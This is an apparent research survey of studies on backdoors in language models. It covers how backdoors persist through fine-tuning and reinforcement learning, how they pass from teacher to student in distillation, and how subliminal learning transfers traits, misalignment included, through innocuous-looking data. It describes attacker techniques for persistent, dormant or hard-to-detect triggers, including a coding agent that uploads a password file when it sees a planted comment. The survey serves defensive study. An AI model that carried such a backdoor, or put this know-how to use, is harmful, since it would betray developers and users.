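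Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020) that an attacker could endanger the models others build from a pretrained language model by planting a backdoor in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that models with a backdoor for writing insecure code kept it through reinforcement learning meant to make them safer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues examine how much of a backdoor survives and why.

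### What one training step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues start from the backdoor's loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the planted response when the trigger is present. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Fine-tuning reduces a different loss, the benign loss, which is computed on the developer's own data. It does this in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the benign loss, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and then subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

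The backdoor's loss has its own gradient with respect to the same weights. To a first approximation, one benign step changes the backdoor's loss by

−η × (benign gradient · backdoor gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients' entries for each weight and adding up the results. The table shows how one step affects three possible backdoors in a model with only two weights, when the learning rate is 0.01 and the benign gradient is (2, 1). Each backdoor starts with a 90% probability of the planted response and therefore a loss of about 0.105.

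| Backdoor gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | −5 | +0.05 | 85.6% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 | 92.7% |

Only the first backdoor conflicts with the developer's training, and it is the only one that gets weaker. The developer's data don't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from them to ignore it. Training on these data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights that the backdoor depends on.

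A backdoor's starting strength also matters, because a very strong one can weaken more before the model stops giving the planted response. Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one backdoored model and gave them all the same benign fine-tuning. Among versions about equally compatible with that training, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time afterwards and the strongest up to 95%. When strength was similar, backdoors in the more compatible versions generally survived better. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so these comparisons separate their effects only roughly.

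The approximation holds only for a small step. If the third backdoor in the table kept improving by 0.03 per step, its loss would be negative after four steps, which would require a probability above 100%. Both gradients change as the weights move, and practical training software also rescales the step for each weight. A backdoor that benign training strengthens at first could fade over the next thousand steps.

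*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a forecast from the starting gradients was wrong. For one ordinary backdoor, the gradients for the backdoor and for benign training had a cosine similarity of 0.20. (This is the inner product divided by the gradients' lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1.) A positive value predicts that benign training will strengthen the backdoor, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Another backdoor, with a similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues describe the first pair of gradients as conflicting, although on the first-order account only a negative value is a conflict. They took the gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer instead of its weights, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the account. The similarities did rank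 the two backdoors correctly, and such a measure may not be able to predict more than the ranking.

### How much survives fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in three small language models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, that made each model refuse to judge whether a film review was positive. They then fine-tuned each model twice, as a cautious user might. The first round used clean film reviews, to remove any problem with that task, and the second used school mathematics and Python programming. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate at release, after the first round and after the second.

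| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100%, 70%, below 30% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Trigger chosen for high success at release | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Designed to persist | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

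The first two rows support the view that ordinary backdoors fade. The third row doesn't, because its backdoors hardly declined from their mediocre initial success rates, even though nobody had designed them to last. The table also shows that a backdoor's success rate at release is a poor predictor of its success rate after further training. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, two backdoors worked every time at release, but after one round of training on clean film reviews, one worked 4% of the time and the other still worked every time.

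Cui and colleagues got the near-perfect results in the last row when they mixed some clean film reviews into the second round so that the models wouldn't forget how to judge them. Without these reviews, the success rate of the persistent backdoor in the larger Qwen model ended at 67% instead of 100%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews ended at about 81% instead of 88%. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor at 100%, but left the model very poor at programming. The backdoor seems to rely on some of the same weights as the skill it attacks, so a developer who takes care to preserve the skill may also preserve the backdoor.

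A developer might not notice that a backdoor has survived fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues used programming data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when given long inputs. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, but the model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. A developer who checked only the new task would have found nothing wrong. This was a single test, though, and the results might have been quite different with another second task.

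In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmless or useful trigger behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, in four chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights. Further training on general instructions often left these behaviours in place, while training on code tended to weaken them. The triggers were part of the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation, and the behaviours survived less well when the new training data contained strong system instructions of their own. This suggests that a backdoor lasts longest when the new data resemble what the model already does. That may not be a general rule, since in the film-review experiments clean examples of the attacked task removed some backdoors and left others untouched.

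### Coding agents, from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

The models in these tests mostly classified text or answered questions. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survived a training process closer to the one companies use for agents. Their backdoor made a coding agent upload a project's password file to an attacker's server when the agent read a certain comment in the code. They planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models and fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing bugs. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks, giving full reward for a working fix and partial reward for one that resembled the correct solution.

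They also tested a second version of the backdoor, which they had strengthened before release to survive further training. In this version, the attacker knew what kind of agent the developer was building but had no access to the developer's data.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
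|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor had worked in all 100 test situations at release, so fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in its success rate. Reinforcement learning changed the results by one or two situations in a hundred. In the tests after each stage of reinforcement learning, the agents never uploaded the file when the comment was absent, so an ordinary trial run wouldn't have revealed what remained of the backdoor.

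In a harder test, which placed the comment at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, two of the rates rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, while the others stayed level. An earlier experiment with the 7-billion-weight model, in which the attacker's and the developer's data overlapped slightly, had produced a bigger rise, from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues say that they can't yet explain the increases or tell whether they would recur.

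It isn't surprising that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning, because the agent never encountered the trigger during this stage and so never lost reward for obeying it. The weights also probably moved much less than in fine-tuning, since the learning rate was at most a hundredth as high and training ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. The agents barely improved at their real work either. On a benchmark of 300 software bugs, the 7-billion-weight model went from fixing 6.7% to 9%, while the 30-billion-weight model got slightly worse. Zhan and colleagues point to a similar result from Boisvert and colleagues, whose agents did get better at their tasks through reinforcement learning while the attack success rate hardly changed. That makes it less likely that the backdoor survived only because the training achieved so little.

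Further fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more when the data were new. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model with the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records, about five more passes. The success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they continued from near that point with 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, it fell to 2%. A possible reason, under the first-order account, is that the benign gradient shrinks as a model comes to fit its data, and so does the inner product that erodes the backdoor. New data restore the gradient. The comparison isn't clean, because the new records were of failed attempts to fix bugs, and Zhan and colleagues didn't check whether the agent still worked well after training on them.

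The largest model fixed 33.7% of the benchmark's bugs before the backdoor training and only 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who compared it with its advertised performance would have had good reason to reject it. The smaller models fixed no bugs before the backdoor training, which also taught them to act as agents, so their results don't show whether a capable attacker could have avoided this loss of performance.

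### Backdoors that fine-tuning wakes up

In all these experiments the backdoor was active at release. An attacker might prefer one that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model, because testing the released model would then reveal nothing, even with the right trigger. The first-order account allows for this. If the benign and backdoor gradients point the same way, clean training can strengthen a backdoor that was too weak to have any effect.

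In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built such dormant backdoors in image encoders, which convert pictures into numbers for a classifier to use. After users fine-tuned the encoders on clean data, the attack success rate was on average 57 percentage points higher than at release, and it reached up to 97%. In one test, the attacker prepared the model with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then caused 87% of the pictures that didn't show a parking lot to be classified as "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best competing method.

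Those earlier methods mostly relied on the user leaving part of the model frozen or fine-tuning it for a task very similar to the original. When users retrained the whole model for a new task, success rates often fell to between 1% and 3%. Jin and colleagues overcame this weakness, but their attacker still has to predict the type of task and the category that the trigger should produce. They don't claim that the backdoor would work in a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task.

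This limits what the result means for language models, which Jin and colleagues did not test. People fine-tune the same language model for medical questions, customer service and programming, and an attacker can't prepare for all of them. But many developers train language models in much the same way to make them helpful assistants, and an attacker could easily foresee that training. The backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents were already active, so the rises they saw are not examples of waking. A defender has reason to test a model again after fine-tuning, even if the base model passed every test.

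### When the descendant does a different job

A backdoor can also affect a descendant model whose task is unrelated to the one the attacker had in mind. Zhang and colleagues, whose backdoored film-review model went on to label encyclopedia entries "Animal", found similar effects in four older language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5). In their main experiments, they froze the backdoored weights and trained only a new final layer for each task. These experiments therefore show what an intact backdoor does on a new task, but not how likely it is to survive training that changes the weights.

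In BERT, the trigger word tended to push all inputs into a single category. A backdoor for positive reviews made a grammar checker label most sentences acceptable, and one for negative reviews made it label most of them unacceptable. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers with and without the trigger, where zero means the trigger made no difference. For the negative-review backdoor, the divergence was 2.5 when T5 classified medical texts and 0.0000 when BART detected spam.

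Such side effects might alert a user to the backdoor, but an attacker can suppress them. When Zhang and colleagues did so, most of the divergences dropped below 0.1, even on tasks they hadn't prepared for, and the original backdoor still worked on more than 99% of film reviews. Such a backdoor could be present in a hundred descendants and do harm only in the few that perform the task the attacker targeted. The others would look clean when users tested them on their own tasks, even with the trigger.

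### Commercial products with heavy retraining

These experiments are a reasonable guide for the many public models that have had one brief round of fine-tuning. An ordinary backdoor would probably work much less often in such a model than in its base, but one designed to survive fine-tuning might still work most of the time.

Commercial products can be much further from their base model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which started from the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the pretraining, added a short round of fine-tuning and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. None of the experiments here included continued pretraining, which exposes a model to far more new text than 5,000 records of bug fixes. New data reduced the success rate to 2%, while repeated data left it at 17%, so continued pretraining might well erase most ordinary backdoors.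 The effect of the long reinforcement learning that follows is harder to judge, because a run of 150 gentle steps is weak evidence about a run many times longer.

Backdoor survival did not vary consistently with model size, so these results offer little help in predicting whether a backdoor would survive in Kimi K2.5, which is far larger than any of the models tested. In the film-review experiments, the rare-word backdoor disappeared completely from the largest model and lasted best in the smallest. Among the coding agents, both kinds of backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model.

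The most persistent backdoors may also do less well outside the settings in which researchers developed them. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method of Cui and colleagues to their 7-billion-weight coding agent, the backdoor worked 52% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same experiment and 99–100% in the film-review models. But combining the two groups' methods raised the rate to 100%, so an attacker could achieve more than 52%.

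On this evidence, a company that retrains a base model heavily can reasonably expect an accidental or careless backdoor to mostly disappear. It can be much less confident about a backdoor from a skilled attacker who expected the retraining, because none of these studies tested one against training on that scale. The company could test its own process by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the base model, retraining the copy in the same way on a smaller scale, and measuring how often the trigger still works.

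## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's backdoor

Developers usually distil a teacher on useful prompts, such as requests for code or summaries. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in these prompts, so the student gets little chance to learn the backdoor.

In De Muri and colleagues' tests of six backdoored teachers, this obstacle protected the students fairly well. All the models were versions of Llama 2, and the training prompts came from Alpaca. The backdoors were designed to make the teachers comply with harmful requests, and the table shows the share of 300 such requests that each model complied with.

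| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A statement of the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Mention of a company | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| One word at the end of the request | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

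Five of the teachers responded to their own triggers less than 40% of the time, which left little for a student to inherit. The teacher whose trigger word came at the end of the request is a better test because it complied with nearly all triggered requests. Its student complied with 2.0% of them, about the same rate as without the trigger. The student whose teacher responded to a company's name complied with about 15 triggered requests and 6 untriggered ones. The difference might be a faint trace of the backdoor or chance.

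Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, had found something similar in smaller models that classify text. Ordinary triggers worked 100% of the time in a teacher that classified customer reviews, but less than 20% of the time in its students. Triggers designed to survive distillation worked 60% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These higher figures probably overstate inheritance. The paper reports that such a trigger stayed effective even when the teacher had no backdoor, so some of the chosen words seem to mislead classifiers on their own.

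### Conditions that occur in ordinary prompts

A student can easily learn a conditional behaviour if the condition is common in its training data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a Gemma teacher inserted advertisements for an invented shop into its summaries of product reviews, but not into its other outputs. The teacher did this in 69.4% of summaries, and a student trained on its text did so in 76.9%. The student's 5,000 training prompts included 500 from the review task, so its training data probably contained more than 300 of these advertisements.

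The behaviour also passed between model families. When a Gemma teacher advertised in 55.6% of summaries, its Qwen student did so in 74.6%. The advertisements appeared in the training text, so the student could learn them without sharing anything else with the teacher. But anyone who read a few dozen training examples could have noticed the same shop's name repeated.

De Muri and colleagues built a backdoor that was harder to notice and still passed to students. Its trigger is a combination of individually common words that rarely occur together, so the teacher's written answers to ordinary prompts look normal. But each word slightly raises the probability of the planted behaviour, and a student trained on the teacher's logits can learn from these small shifts.

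They tested two planted behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The next table gives the results for students distilled on Alpaca, the dataset the attacker expected them to use. Each cell gives the rate with the trigger, then without it.

| Teacher and student | Complies with harmful requests | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9%, 1.9% | 62.8%, 1.9% |
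| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3%, 45.3% | 49.7%, 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3%, 5.1% | 62.8%, 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7%, 21.1% | 68.6%, 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly in all four cases, even to a Mistral model from a different developer. The results for harmful requests are less clear. The Mistral student complied just as often without the trigger, so it had become less cautious but had not acquired a backdoor. The Qwen student did respond to the trigger, but it also complied with 45.3% of untriggered harmful requests, which any basic safety test would reveal.

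How well the attacker guessed the dataset mattered a lot. The Llama 3.2 student answered 50.2% of triggered prompts in French when the developer used programming exercises instead of Alpaca, but only 13.4% with ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On the same two datasets, the student complied with 8.9% and 7.8% of triggered harmful requests, compared with about 2% without the trigger. However, students of a clean teacher also complied with about 9% of harmful requests. An attacker therefore needs a reasonable idea of which prompts developers will use, which is easier to guess because a few public datasets are popular.

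The developer's training settings also affected how strongly the student inherited the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues trained some students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased compliance with triggered harmful requests from 22.9% to 48.2%, while the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 60% to 58%. A developer could therefore double how often an inherited backdoor works without seeing much change in ordinary performance.

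### When a few prompts contain the trigger

In these tests, nobody deliberately put the full trigger in the student's training prompts. But developers often collect prompts from the web or from users, and an attacker might slip in some that contain the trigger. Sumit and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers that they had trained to refuse ordinary requests when the prompt contained a rare two-letter string. Each teacher answered 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the string. A smaller student from the same family then trained on the teacher's answers and logits.

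They changed nothing about the trigger except its position. It always came at the end of the prompt for some teachers and their students, and at a random point between words for others. They made three teachers of each kind in each family to see how much the results depended on chance.

Sumit and colleagues gave the students the same test as the teachers, with six other two-letter strings in place of the trigger, and calculated each model's selectivity:

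selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the six other strings

A perfectly selective backdoor scores 1, and a model that refuses about equally often after the trigger and after other strings scores about 0. With randomly placed triggers, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of the time after the trigger and 51% of the time after the other strings, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% of the time after the trigger and 19% of the time after the other strings, so their selectivity was −0.03.

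The students did not inherit the backdoor in any useful sense, but they refused 12% of ordinary instructions, compared with 2% for their teachers. The teachers' conditional behaviour had become a weak general tendency to refuse, which ordinary testing could find.

The table gives the average selectivity for all six combinations. The last column is for students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. Their training data paired the clean prompts with human-written answers and the 150 triggered prompts with the fixed refusal.

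| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With randomly placed triggers, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. A less selective student can still respond strongly to the trigger. Gemma students refused 79% of the time after the trigger, but they also refused 26% of the time after other strings, compared with 14% for their teachers. A tester would therefore be more likely to set off the backdoor by accident in these students than in their teachers.

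With triggers at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen students refused 95% of the time after the trigger and 44% of the time after other strings, while their teachers had refused almost equally often after either. Distillation had made the backdoor more precise, which would make it harder to discover by trying random strings.

An ordinary sentence can also serve as a trigger. Sumit and colleagues gave some Qwen teachers a trigger sentence about the regulatory climate, and those teachers' students refused 96% of the time after it. But the students also refused 56% of the time after other sentences, compared with 45% for the teachers. Some of these other sentences only asked for a concise answer or numbered steps, as users often do.

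### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

The Llama and Gemma students without a teacher were almost as selective as the distilled ones when the trigger came at the end. They refused 87% to 93% of the time after the trigger, so the 150 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor without a backdoored teacher.

Sumit and colleagues suggest a simple explanation, though their experiments don't prove it. If the string is always at the end of the prompt and followed by the same refusal, the 150 examples form one consistent pattern. But if it is placed at random, its surroundings differ in each example, and a small model may not learn what the examples have in common. The teacher made a much bigger difference with random placement, at least in Llama and Gemma.

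Two other results suggest that the data, more than the teacher, determine which inputs set off a student's backdoor. The three Llama teachers with triggers at the end had selectivities from 0.09 to 0.61, but their students all had selectivities of about 0.91. Three Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end also responded when it appeared inside the prompt, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of such prompts, because the trigger had always come at the end of their training prompts. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle of a sentence would wrongly conclude that these students were nearly clean.

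Qwen was the exception because its students needed the teacher to learn the backdoor reliably. Without a teacher, they refused only about 10% of the time after the trigger. Students that trained on the teacher's text without its logits refused 62% of the time. Both groups trained on the same refusals to the 150 triggered prompts, so the improvement must have come from the other 2,850 answers, which were harmless. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can imitate another model's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. If that is right, harmless answers from a clean model might have helped just as much.

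These results make it harder to work out who is responsible for a backdoor. If a company finds a backdoor in its student and discovers that the teacher responds to the same string, the student may still not have inherited the backdoor. Somebody might have added 150 complete examples to the student's training data, each with a triggered prompt and a refusal, and the student could have learned the backdoor from these even if the teacher had been clean.

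The company could follow Sumit and colleagues' advice and train another student on the same prompts without the teacher. If the backdoor reappears, the poisoned examples are sufficient to produce it. The test can't show who wrote those examples, because a backdoored teacher would have given the same refusals to the triggered prompts. To find out who did, the company needs a record of which model or person wrote each answer.

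The remedy also depends on these records. If the company discards the suspect teacher but keeps its answers, the next student may learn the same backdoor. If a clean teacher answers all the prompts again, it will normally give ordinary answers to those containing the trigger, which removes the refusals from the data.

### A clean teacher with poisoned data

A student model can sometimes acquire an attacker's backdoor even when its teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies models that sort small pictures into ten categories. The backdoor was meant to make the student label a deer as a frog whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. The teacher was clean, and the attacker could tamper only with the data used for distillation.

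In ordinary poisoning, the attacker adds the square to pictures of deer and labels them as frogs. This worked nearly every time when the student learned only from the labels. It almost never worked when the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher still classified the pictures as deer. A clean teacher therefore protects its student from this kind of attack.

The protection failed when the attacker used altered pictures that still looked like deer to people but that the clean teacher classified as frogs, in agreement with the false labels. Ma and colleagues tried eleven ways of altering the pictures. Six produced students that classified more than 90% of deer marked with the square as frogs, even when the test pictures had no other alteration. Students trained on clean data made this error 3% to 4% of the time. With the least successful method, the rate was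 only 6% to 13%, so getting the teacher to misclassify the training pictures doesn't guarantee a backdoor in the student.

The attack still worked about 75% of the time when the attacker replaced only a tenth of the deer pictures, or about 1% of the whole dataset. It also worked between different types of model. In one such test, which used larger photographs, the student classified 98% of marked chihuahuas as Egyptian cats, but that figure overstates the attack's effect because a student trained on clean data already made the same mistake 39% of the time.

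Ma and colleagues didn't test language models. With those, an attacker would need prompts that lead a clean teacher to write the planted response. Boisvert and colleagues describe a fairly similar attack, in which a clean agent follows instructions hidden on a web page. In both cases, inspecting the teacher would reveal nothing wrong, because the fault is in the material it was given.

### When a student is likely to inherit a backdoor

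The most important condition is that the student's training prompts contain the trigger, or at least parts of it. When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts, students in all three families refused at most 2.4% of the time after the trigger. With the trigger at the end, Qwen students refused 7% of the time when trained on 60 triggered prompts, 95% with 150 and 98% with 300.

The dataset had 3,000 prompts each time, so the experiment can't show whether the effect depended on the number of triggered prompts or their share of the data. In a set of 52,000 prompts, 150 triggered prompts (0.3%) might be enough if the number matters, but an attacker would need about 2,600 to reach the same 5% if the share matters.

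Placement mattered too, but only once enough prompts contained the trigger. With 60 triggered prompts, Qwen's students refused about 7% of the time whether the trigger came at the end or at a random point. With 150, they refused 95% of the time when it came at the end and 16% when it was placed randomly. Even with 300 randomly placed triggers, the students did not learn a selective backdoor. They refused about 35% of the time after the trigger and 34% after other strings. An attacker who can always put the trigger in the same position has a much better chance of passing on the backdoor, though the student may then respond to the trigger only in that position.

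Withholding logits gives limited protection if the training prompts contain the trigger. The Qwen students that learned from text alone still refused 62% of the time, compared with 95% for those that also had logits. In the advertising experiments, logits raised the students' rate by at most about four points. But a student probably needs logits to inherit a backdoor like De Muri and colleagues' combination of common words, which changes the teacher's probabilities while leaving nearly all its written answers normal. A developer who uses only the text of a closed commercial model is therefore less exposed to that kind of backdoor, but is still exposed to triggered prompts hidden in the data.

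Students of the same backdoored teacher may inherit different forms of its backdoor, or none. If three companies use the same teacher but collect their own prompts, the trigger might work only at the end of a prompt in one student, anywhere in a prompt in another, and not at all in the third. Companies that also use the same prompts are more likely to get the same backdoor.

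## How traits pass through data that never mentions them

A student rarely learns a backdoor when the trigger is missing from its training data, but subliminal learning can give it a trait that the data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described this effect, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Other researchers have since confirmed the effect but disagree about how it works and how often it would happen outside a laboratory.

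### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series a system prompt stating that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked this teacher model to continue lists of numbers, then filtered out the 23% to 38% of answers that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They used 10,000 of the remaining answers to fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt.

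They then asked the student about its favourite animal in many wordings, and repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students whose teacher had a favourite named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had none. The second group was a control, since training on numbers might by itself change how a model answers questions about animals. Both groups trained on the same amount of the same kind of data, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

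The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about math problems, and it passed on harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. One teacher was misaligned and gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another version of the experiment, they kept only reasoning that looked harmless and led to a correct answer. The misaligned teacher's student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

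Faint references to the trait that the filters missed probably don't explain the transfer, because neither reading the data nor showing it to a model in its prompt reliably revealed any. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher also passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student, although a hidden reference to owls should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

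### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. A simplified version assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by *d*, a list of small changes, one per weight.

Now give both models the same unrelated prompt. The Jacobian, *J*, is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight increases. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about *Jd*. The student trains to close this gap. If its loss is half the squared gap, one training step with learning rate η changes its weights by

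η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this step with *d* measures whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction. The result is zero only if the trait has no first-order effect on the teacher's outputs for that prompt.

Moving along *d* also brings the student closer to the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss, *d* points in the direction that reduces this loss, so a small step by the student with a positive component along *d* reduces it too. This holds even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait.

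For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with *J* = (1, 2) and *d* = (0.3, −0.1). The gap between the two models' outputs is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.1. With η = 1, the student's step is 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). The inner product of this step with *d* is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which equals 0.1² and so matches the formula.

A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, *K*. If its output happens to equal the teacher's output from before the teacher acquired the trait, the gap is still 0.1 and the student's step is η*K*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of this step with *d* is η(*Kd*) · (*Jd*), which can have either sign because it isn't a square. If *K* = (−1, 1), the step is (−0.1, 0.1) and the inner product is −0.04, so the student moves away from the teacher's direction. If *K* = (2, 1), the inner product is +0.05. Even a positive value might not give this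 student the trait, because the same weights can have different functions in another model.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's step but not that the step is a useful size. In the first example, a learning rate of 1 is too high. The student overshoots, and the output gap goes from 0.1 to −0.4. Its weights end up farther from the teacher's than they started, even though the inner product was positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the weights get slightly closer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the same guarantee for a student and teacher with a shared starting point, and finds that the alignment weakens when the student imitates very few of the teacher's outputs.

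Real training also takes many steps, and *J* changes as the weights move. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as a statement about the first step near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved farther from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may later match the teacher's outputs through changes unrelated to the trait. The theorem also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's logits on unfiltered data, whereas the owl student learned from filtered text. Sampled text produces the same training step on average as logits do, but with a lot of random variation, and filtering the text can bias the step.

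Cloud and colleagues trained a small teacher network to classify handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs that were left out of this training. They then trained a student with the same starting weights, over many steps, to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits, although it never trained on digit images or labels.

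Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment and measured the gradients during training. Their students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The gradient for imitating the teacher agreed with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles, but this slight alignment was enough to teach the students a lot.

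### Which numbers contain the signal

None of this explains which numbers in a list reveal a model's preference for owls. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that models link certain words to certain numbers, so anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) that traits could pass without such links.

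Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different things. For example, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might continue most lists with the same digits, but occasionally one would choose a 3 and the other an 8. When the researchers excluded these tokens from the student's training, the preference mostly did not pass to the student.

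That is partly expected, since the places where all teachers agree contain little information about which teacher wrote the list. It is more surprising that so few places matter, and that fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough. The result also helps explain why people and models found nothing when they read the data. To detect the trait, they would have had to know how several differently biased copies of the model would have continued each list.

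Even with a full list of divergence tokens, we would not know why learning to write a 3 instead of an 8 makes a model prefer owls.

### Whether the student learns a steering vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that a student model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it by learning a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They argue that prompting a teacher model with "You love cats" affects it in much the same way as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, and it also changes any number sequences the teacher writes, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering the teacher's output removes mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the number sequences. A student trained on those sequences can reproduce the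 changes by learning a similar vector, which then makes it talk about cats as well.

To find a teacher's vector, Blank and colleagues ran the model on the same prompts with and without the trait prompt and averaged the difference in its activations. They found the student's vector by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. Then they added or removed each vector to see whether the preference changed.

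| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed the vector from the teacher but kept its trait prompt | Its students acquired almost none of the preference |
| Added the vector to a teacher that had no trait prompt | Its students acquired the preference |
| Undid the student's change along its learned vector | More than half of the preference disappeared |
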